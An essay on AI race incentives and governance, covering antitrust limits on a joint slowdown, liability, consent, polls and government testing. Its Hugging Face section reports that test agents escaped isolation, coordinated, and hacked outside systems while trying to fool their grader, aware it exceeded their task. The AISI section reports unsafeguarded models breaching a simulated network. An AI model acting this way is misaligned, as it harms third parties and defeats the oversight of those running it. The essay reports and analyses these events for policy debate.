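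The table treats the race as a single round, but real firms release models every few months and can retaliate. Suppose each firm threatens to race forever once the other races. Racing then gains a firm 2 points now and loses it 3 in every later round, so the firm does better by taking care if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But the threat works only if firms can see each other racing, which is difficult when it happens inside a training run. The threat also depends on there being later rounds, so a company has little to fear from it if it expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead.

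The payoffs may be wrong too. If a careless release could also ruin the firm that races, racing against a careful rival might be worth 5 rather than 8. Each firm would then race only if it expected the other to. Firms would need reassurance that their rival is being careful more than they would need punishment, and outside inspectors could provide that reassurance.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race among several teams to build AI and found that adding teams can increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that teams skimp more on safety the more they know about one another's progress. This complicates the case for making companies disclose more, though knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing how careful it is. National penalties also don't reach firms abroad, which is why rivalry with China comes up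 in nearly every argument about how fast to develop AI.

The table also includes only the two firms, though a race may greatly benefit customers and harm bystanders. On these numbers alone, a safety agreement looks just like a price-fixing cartel, since in both cases two firms compete less and are better off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the full extent of their ability, it had relaxed the safeguards its products carry. The agents were supposed to have no access to one another or to the internet.

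METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face. A flaw in the test had given many agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined anyway. The grader did not make the check they were trying to defeat, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

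METR's account comes from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but METR wrote that nothing important had been removed without disclosure. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. They also admitted that their wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in after accidents affected some of their wording.

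Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and call in law enforcement. It found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

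Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, after the agents had attacked OpenAI's own network. The company connected the two events the next day and disclosed this publicly on July 21. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A team inside the company saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, Axios reports, and on June 27 a security alert led staff to the same activity, but those on call decided the test could continue.

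The costs to outsiders were real but small. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, but worries that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm within six to twelve months. The incident is not an example of the judgment-proof problem, because OpenAI could easily have paid for all the damage. The company had strong financial reasons to prevent the attack and still failed to, apparently because nobody in charge had understood what the agents could do. Better incentives might have made it look harder, but it still would not have known what to look for, and an outside inspector might have missed the same signs.

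Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by delaying large training runs and the release of its Astra model, and said it would slow its development while it overhauled its research systems. In the table above, a firm never slows down while its rival races, so a public accident evidently changes the payoffs. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, so caution may have become the more profitable choice for a while.

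On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state regards the Hugging Face hack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, but that hardly excuses OpenAI.

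The suit relies partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. States have tried it against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019 but lost it on appeal two years later. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and to take away any profit from the practices he objects to. The second remedy is relevant to Shavell's model because it removes the gain from carelessness, however large the harm, and a firm can normally afford to give back what it gained.

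### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

In the United States, it could be illegal for AI companies to stop racing by agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one. Good intentions are a weak defence, as the National Society of Professional Engineers found in 1978. It had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that a defendant cannot excuse a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses.

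History gives some support to this severe view of companies' incentives. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to cooperate on reducing exhaust pollution. In 1969, the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it.

AI companies faced a lawsuit within a week of discussing a slowdown. On September 12, 2026 Amodei published his proposal for pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. As Huamani reports, they argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company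 slowing down by itself or to all of them asking Congress for a law. It is for the court to decide whether four public expressions of support amount to an agreement, and the companies can fairly say that they spoke openly.

Amodei had foreseen this difficulty, and in the same essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a waiver. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that joint work had begun.

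Politicians of different kinds disliked the idea of an antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's dismissal of the idea and describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption rather than a narrow one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of firms that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. The idea also had supporters in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported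 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Ferguson's inference is hasty. In the payoff table, a firm that wants everyone to be careful would accept either a penalty or an enforceable agreement, and might well ask for both. A would-be cartel might also ask for both, so the request is poor evidence of either motive.

Specialists tend to think that the companies need less than they asked for. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, had already argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver would lead one to think. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the two federal antitrust agencies are revising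 the general guidelines on how competitors may cooperate, which date from 2000.

Antitrust law probably leaves companies enough room to share safety research, warn one another about incidents and agree on common tests. It is much less likely to allow a joint limit on how fast models improve, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would end the race. A statute that set such a limit would raise no antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. So companies can hardly control the pace of the whole American industry unless the state imposes a limit or permits them to agree on one.

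### Making the companies pay

Someone who distrusts regulators can accept all this and still prefer to leave decisions with the companies, but make them liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation. Liability is better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, as AI companies surely do. Nobody has to list precautions in advance, and a firm has a reason to look for dangers that officials haven't thought of. Regulation is better when the harm may exceed the firm's assets or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

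Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has tried to fix the first of those weaknesses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which courts would treat as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. If a small accident could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Companies would then pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster before one happened.

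In the earlier example, a firm with $500 billion could not pay $4.5 trillion of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster. If there are twenty minor accidents of the same kind for every such disaster, courts could charge the firm a twentieth of that unpaid amount, or $225 billion, in punitive damages for each minor accident. Without the precaution, the firm expects 0.4 minor accidents and therefore $90 billion in punitive damages, plus the $10 billion it already expected to pay for the disaster. The total is $100 billion, which equals society's expected loss. If the precaution halves both kinds of accident, the total falls to $50 billion, so the firm gains by spending $20 billion on it.

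To do this, a court would have to estimate how likely a small accident was to become a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, one expert might testify that the chance was one in ten thousand and another that it was one in a hundred, and the damages would differ a hundredfold. Juries would then face the same uncertainty that makes it hard for agencies to regulate AI. Current law is also an obstacle. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages. If a minor accident did $100 million of harm, the $225 billion in the example would be 2,250 times that amount.

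Both ordinary liability and Weil's version depend on the victim finding out who was responsible. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Higher damages for near misses also give companies more reason to keep quiet about them, so Weil's scheme would probably need a duty to report incidents, which is a mild form of oversight. The scheme also can do nothing about a disaster that comes without near misses first.

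Compulsory insurance is another way to address the same gap. In the example, full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the firm would again choose to take the precaution. If the model were not worth the $70 billion total for insurance and the precaution, the firm would not build it, and society would be better off. Firms will not buy such cover voluntarily. As Shavell points out, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

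The effect of liability insurance on a firm's care depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can, it will charge careless firms more, but otherwise a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Shavell's example is a nuclear utility whose insurer can check the safety equipment but not how well the operators are trained. AI safety is more like the training than the equipment, and includes things like how an on-call employee responds to an alert. An insurer would probably want something like an embedded evaluator before quoting a price. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that asset requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile.

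An insurer would also need enough money to pay claims. The world's reinsurers, who insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital between them at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon. That is a seventh of the losses in the example, and it must also cover other disasters, such as hurricanes. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, which together now provide around $16 billion, and limits their liability beyond that. Congress never treated this as a substitute for licensing reactors. For AI, compulsory insurance looks most useful for accidents that cause millions to tens of billions of dollars in damage, where it would compensate victims and give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers. The SAFE AI Act also addresses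 liability.

### Reputation and the "race to the top"

Companies also worry about their reputations, and this pressure works faster than the courts. It is strongest when a company's own customers are at risk. A company whose model leaked its clients' files would lose clients within days. The Hugging Face attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, so customers who cared only about good service had no reason to leave.

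Sometimes a whole industry shares one reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities understood that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each plant and shares the results with the other companies' chief executives. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The institute has about the best record of any self-regulation, and AI companies could copy much of the arrangement. But the utilities did not compete with one another for customers as AI companies do, and they had a federal regulator with the power to shut them down.

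Amodei's "race to the top" is a strategy that relies on reputation. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, then lets recruits, and sometimes customers or the press, push rivals to adopt it. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the payoff table, the strategy adds a reward for care, whereas a regulator would add a penalty for racing. Any reward above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, without the need for a law.

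The evidence that the reward is that large comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing it. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A more public test is the use of embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in September 2026. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo's staff in. This fits a race to the top, but OpenAI had also just suffered the Hugging Face attack, and the White House was recommending similar steps.

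The mechanism suits practices that outsiders can see and that barely slow a company down, and the use of evaluators meets both conditions fairly well. It is much less suited to getting companies to slow down. Amodei concedes that a company influences its rivals most when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that slowed down for safety would gradually lose the lead that makes its example most effective. The mechanism also relies only on pressure from people who deal with the company. A talented researcher can turn down a job and a large customer can cancel a contract, but Hugging Face's engineers, who spent that July rebuilding their servers, had no such leverage over OpenAI's testing.

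## Who is entitled to decide: companies, the public or the state

Suppose OpenAI had paid Hugging Face for every hour its engineers spent rebuilding servers. There would be no externality, because the company that chose the risk would have borne its whole cost. Hugging Face could still complain that nobody had asked for its consent. The argument from consent extends this complaint to everyone. On this view, a few private firms should not make irreversible choices for all of humanity, even if they choose well and no market has failed.

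### The argument from consent

Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence could transform or end the lives of people who want no part in it.
2. Those people cannot opt out, and nobody may be able to undo the result.
3. Imposing such a risk on people without authority from them wrongs them, however well it turns out.
4. Customers and shareholders can give a company authority only over their own money and their own risks.
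5. So the companies may not make this decision by themselves.

The third step is the controversial one. An analogy supports it: a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a political version of this argument in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree if they live under a power that could interfere with them at will, even if whoever holds it is kind.

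But being affected by a decision does not always give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but none gets a vote because none had a right to marry her. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses work to an AI model has a weaker claim to a veto than someone whose life the model endangers, because people have a right not to be killed but no right to keep their customers. The consent argument therefore applies only to the graver dangers, so it still needs the premise that AI's effects may be very large.

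Consent to AI risk cannot mean that everyone must agree. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, so requiring unanimous consent would forbid driving. Delaying AI can also harm people without their consent, such as patients who die before an AI-designed drug arrives. Endangering people is arguably worse than failing to rescue them, but people will disagree about how much worse. In practice, consent has to mean a procedure that gives both sides a voice, usually a legislature.

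The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in". Scientific agreement alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent".

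In 2023 the same institute asked only for a six-month pause. The new text is a call for a global ban with no end date, as one signatory explained in Asia Times. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as signatories. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The variety of names is evidence that the idea doesn't belong to one political camp. Because signatories choose themselves, their number isn't evidence for or against public consent.

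The statement leaves open how much buy-in counts as strong, who would measure it, and in which countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous Congress could not consent for everyone else. A prohibition also needs somebody to enforce it. That would be governments, so a protest against the unaccountable power of companies ends up asking for a good deal of power elsewhere. (In the US, the Ban Superintelligence Act would create it by statute.)

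### Karpf's reply to Amodei

Five days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, responded with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise any that got in its way.

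Embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company have no comparable government backing. Pay is a second problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An embedded evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, while an evaluator who is paid the same by people invested in Anthropic is hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts.

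METR disclosed that one of its assessors had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which shows that this temptation exists and that people can resist it. Government bank examiners face it too, since banks recruit them. Karpf overstates the case in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has asked for binding laws. Karpf's stronger objection is that letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake, whatever its leaders intend.

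This worry about conflicts of interest would disappear if Anthropic's interests happened to match the public's, but the consent argument would remain. Both are reasons to hand the decision to elected representatives, which helps less if the representatives depend on the industry. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, thinks they do. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he doubts Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it". He is alleging regulatory capture, and he would rather rely on a president and cabinet willing to break with the industry.

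### What Americans tell pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 91% think it is very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. It also found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% favour requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

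Many respondents probably took that wording to describe a benefit, although it sounds like a cost. In another survey of adults, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (published October 8, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the same poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

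Support for strict measures drops when people can choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. A year earlier, 64% had felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, according to survey figures a reader posted beneath plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). "Superhuman" is a higher bar than "powerful", which may explain part of the gap. The choice of answers probably explains much of the rest, because someone who prefers a halt to carrying on may still prefer a slowdown.

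Few people base their vote on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. Given those alternatives, any other result was unlikely. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October New York Times and Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% gave AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote.

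When asked more directly, majorities still favour restraint. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. In December, Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that has argued for stronger laws, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown, as Hashim and colleagues report. Some voters also decided 41 ballot measures about data centres in November, and 40 went against the data centres, by the count in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Unlike polls, those votes have legal force, but people can vote against a data centre because of its noise and electricity use without having any view on superintelligence.

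Polls like these are good evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly approved of what the companies are doing. They also give legislators a democratic reason to act. They cannot show that a particular bill is wise, because hardly any respondents have read one, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban. Nor can they establish whether AI threatens human survival, and a majority has no right to set aside a minority's legal protections.

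Polls don't settle who should decide. Fox News presented its own poll in late 2025 as showing that voters wanted to go slowly on AI but did not know who should guide its development. Harbath found in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The same voters were deeply sceptical of the federal government awarding multi-billion-dollar AI contracts.

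Elected leaders can also disagree with the public. In September, President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats this response as bad politics as well as bad policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Trump's election gives him an authority that no survey can match, but hardly anyone in 2024 was voting on self-improving AI, so his decisions about it do not necessarily represent the public's views.

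### What a government could do with the power

A government can compel people in ways that a company cannot. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that regulation can coerce people who are sceptical of the risks, and that there is some chance they are right. He concludes that rules should impose the least burden needed to achieve their purpose, and that stronger rules should follow only if the evidence becomes stronger.

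Deliberate abuse of power is a greater worry than honest mistakes. Repressive governments have always needed many helpers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers, for a population of 16 million. AI could read everyone's messages with almost no staff or informers. Human helpers can also refuse orders, and the coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. They apply the argument to heads of AI companies as well as heads of state.

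Oversight might add to this danger. An agency that can block a model's release can also delay it because the company has annoyed the president, or demand changes to the model's political answers. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covered only government purchases, but a licensing office could apply such a standard to every model on the market.

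The clearest recent case was a dispute over a military contract rather than oversight powers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

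The Pentagon could make a version of the consent argument, since voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the country defends itself, and nobody elected Anthropic. The company could answer that any supplier may decline a job, and that "lawful" permits too much when the law is out of date. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Both sides had a point, and Congress was the obvious body to settle the matter because it could have written rules for such surveillance that bound the Pentagon whichever company it used.

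The Pentagon relied on its buying power and existing procurement law, so declining to regulate AI companies doesn't prevent a government from obtaining powerful AI. It may only leave the government with cruder ways to pressure them.

### Should the state build it?

Some people would go further and have the government run frontier development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. He thought it should, because no start-up could protect the technology from Chinese spies or be trusted with its military uses. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. America has nationalised a technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on nuclear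 materials, and private companies could not own reactors until the law changed in 1954.

A single national project would end the race between American companies, and it could spend on safety without having to satisfy shareholders. It would also answer to elected officials, at least on paper, but a secret project could be less accountable to the public than Anthropic is now. Most of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A national project would also leave the government inspecting itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because critics thought it put promotion first.

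Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite sabotage by foreign rivals. A president probably could not seize the companies without Congress. When Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could authorise a takeover of AI companies, but it would have to compensate the owners, at enormous cost.

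### Free speech and property

Licensing leaves the companies in private hands but also faces objections. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which stop speech before anyone can hear it. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the requirement, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime, so the question never got a final answer.

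Publishing an open-weight model is the closest modern parallel. But a person can read source code to learn how a program works, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little to any reader, so courts may treat them more like a machine. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It held that the code was speech but that the government could regulate what the code did. By that logic, a licence that depends on whether a model can help build a biological weapon has a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, though one that depends on opinions in the model's output probably doesn't.

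The property objection is that people may use what they have built without asking permission. Few of its defenders extend this to uses that seriously endanger others, so it is a stronger objection to licensing harmless models than dangerous ones. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but courts seldom treat a safety rule as a taking, even if it is expensive to follow. But in 1984 the Supreme Court held that the trade secrets in Monsanto's pesticide data were property, and that the government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep them confidential and then disclosed them. An agency that inspects AI models would need to be careful about promising confidentiality.

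### Guarding against both dangers

A law with a narrow purpose can restrain companies without giving officials broad discretion. It might let an agency consider whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or resists human control, but forbid it to consider the politics of the model or its maker. It could also bar the agency from sharing what it learns for other uses. But Congress can remove such limits. In 1942, it suspended the legal confidentiality of census answers, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, D.C.

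Courts can enforce the limits, and they have experience with licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there. An AI statute could set the same requirements. But courts protect companies better than the public, because a developer that an agency turns down can sue, while a person who thinks the agency approved a dangerous model will usually struggle to get a court to hear the case.

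Independent agencies are supposed to protect decisions from both the industry and the president. Their independence also puts them further from voters, which makes them an awkward fit for an argument about consent. That independence may not last. In March 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three leading bills in Congress would not make the new regulator independent but would put it inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

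Having several developers prevents any one company, or a government that controls it, from holding all the most capable systems, but it offers much less protection when a government needs only one willing supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, though it said its terms included similar limits. Competition also pressures developers to take less care, so this safeguard against the state makes the companies more dangerous unless some rule binds them all.

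Requiring an agency to publish its tests, verdicts and reasons would take little effort and reduce both dangers, because journalists and rival companies could notice if it was lenient to large firms or harsh to the president's critics. The agency would have to withhold some details, such as how a model helped make a pathogen, but it could still publish the rule it applied. It could share some of what it withheld with Congress. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee of both chambers and both parties, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. That earlier committee saw secrets that most of Congress did not, but it also became one of nuclear power's main promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

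The consent argument supports giving the people who bear the risk a way to learn who decided and on what grounds, and to vote out those responsible. State control alone doesn't achieve that. The administration's voluntary framework relies on a secret benchmark, and Congress has not passed a statute for it. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as essentially a formal version of the administration's current approach. Writing that approach into law would give the government more power over a company that refuses to cooperate. It could also reduce the president's discretion, if the law set a published standard and let a court overturn decisions that ignored it.

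## Whether a government has the knowledge, speed and reach

A published standard for AI models is useful only if officials can tell which models meet it. They must also finish testing a model before a newer one replaces it. A rule that binds American companies may achieve little if dangerous models come from other countries. Sceptics cite these three difficulties against the fourth premise, that a government can improve on what companies would do alone.

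### How a government tests a model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It is a research body inside a government department and cannot require developers to hand over a model, so it depends on their cooperation. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built.

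OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from November 10 to 13, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI also tested two older models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's public products have safeguards that limit help with hacking, but AISI ran the models without them to measure what the models can do. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use.

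The models had to attack a "cyber range", a simulated network of computers, from start to finish. Testers used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles from hacking contests, in which the player looks for a hidden piece of data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find, so a model had to discover a way through that the designers did not know about.

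Each model worked without human help or internet access. AISI repeated the attempt several times and counted how often the model succeeded.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded 78% of the time would get twelve successes in a row only about once in twenty tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate in this setting is probably higher than that. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody has measured how long human attackers would take to get through the same network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage compared the model's five hours with five months of human work, but people spent those months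 building the network.

AISI also reported that it had misconfigured the range, so the models could reach more of the internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team on watch, so the runs didn't test whether a model could stay hidden from one.

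Even with these limits, a few days' access was enough for AISI, a government body, to check OpenAI's most alarming statement about its own product. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. One way to reach that level is to carry out a novel attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. It also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

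The result had no legal consequences. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted more help with security work. AISI published its findings two weeks later.

### What the tests leave open

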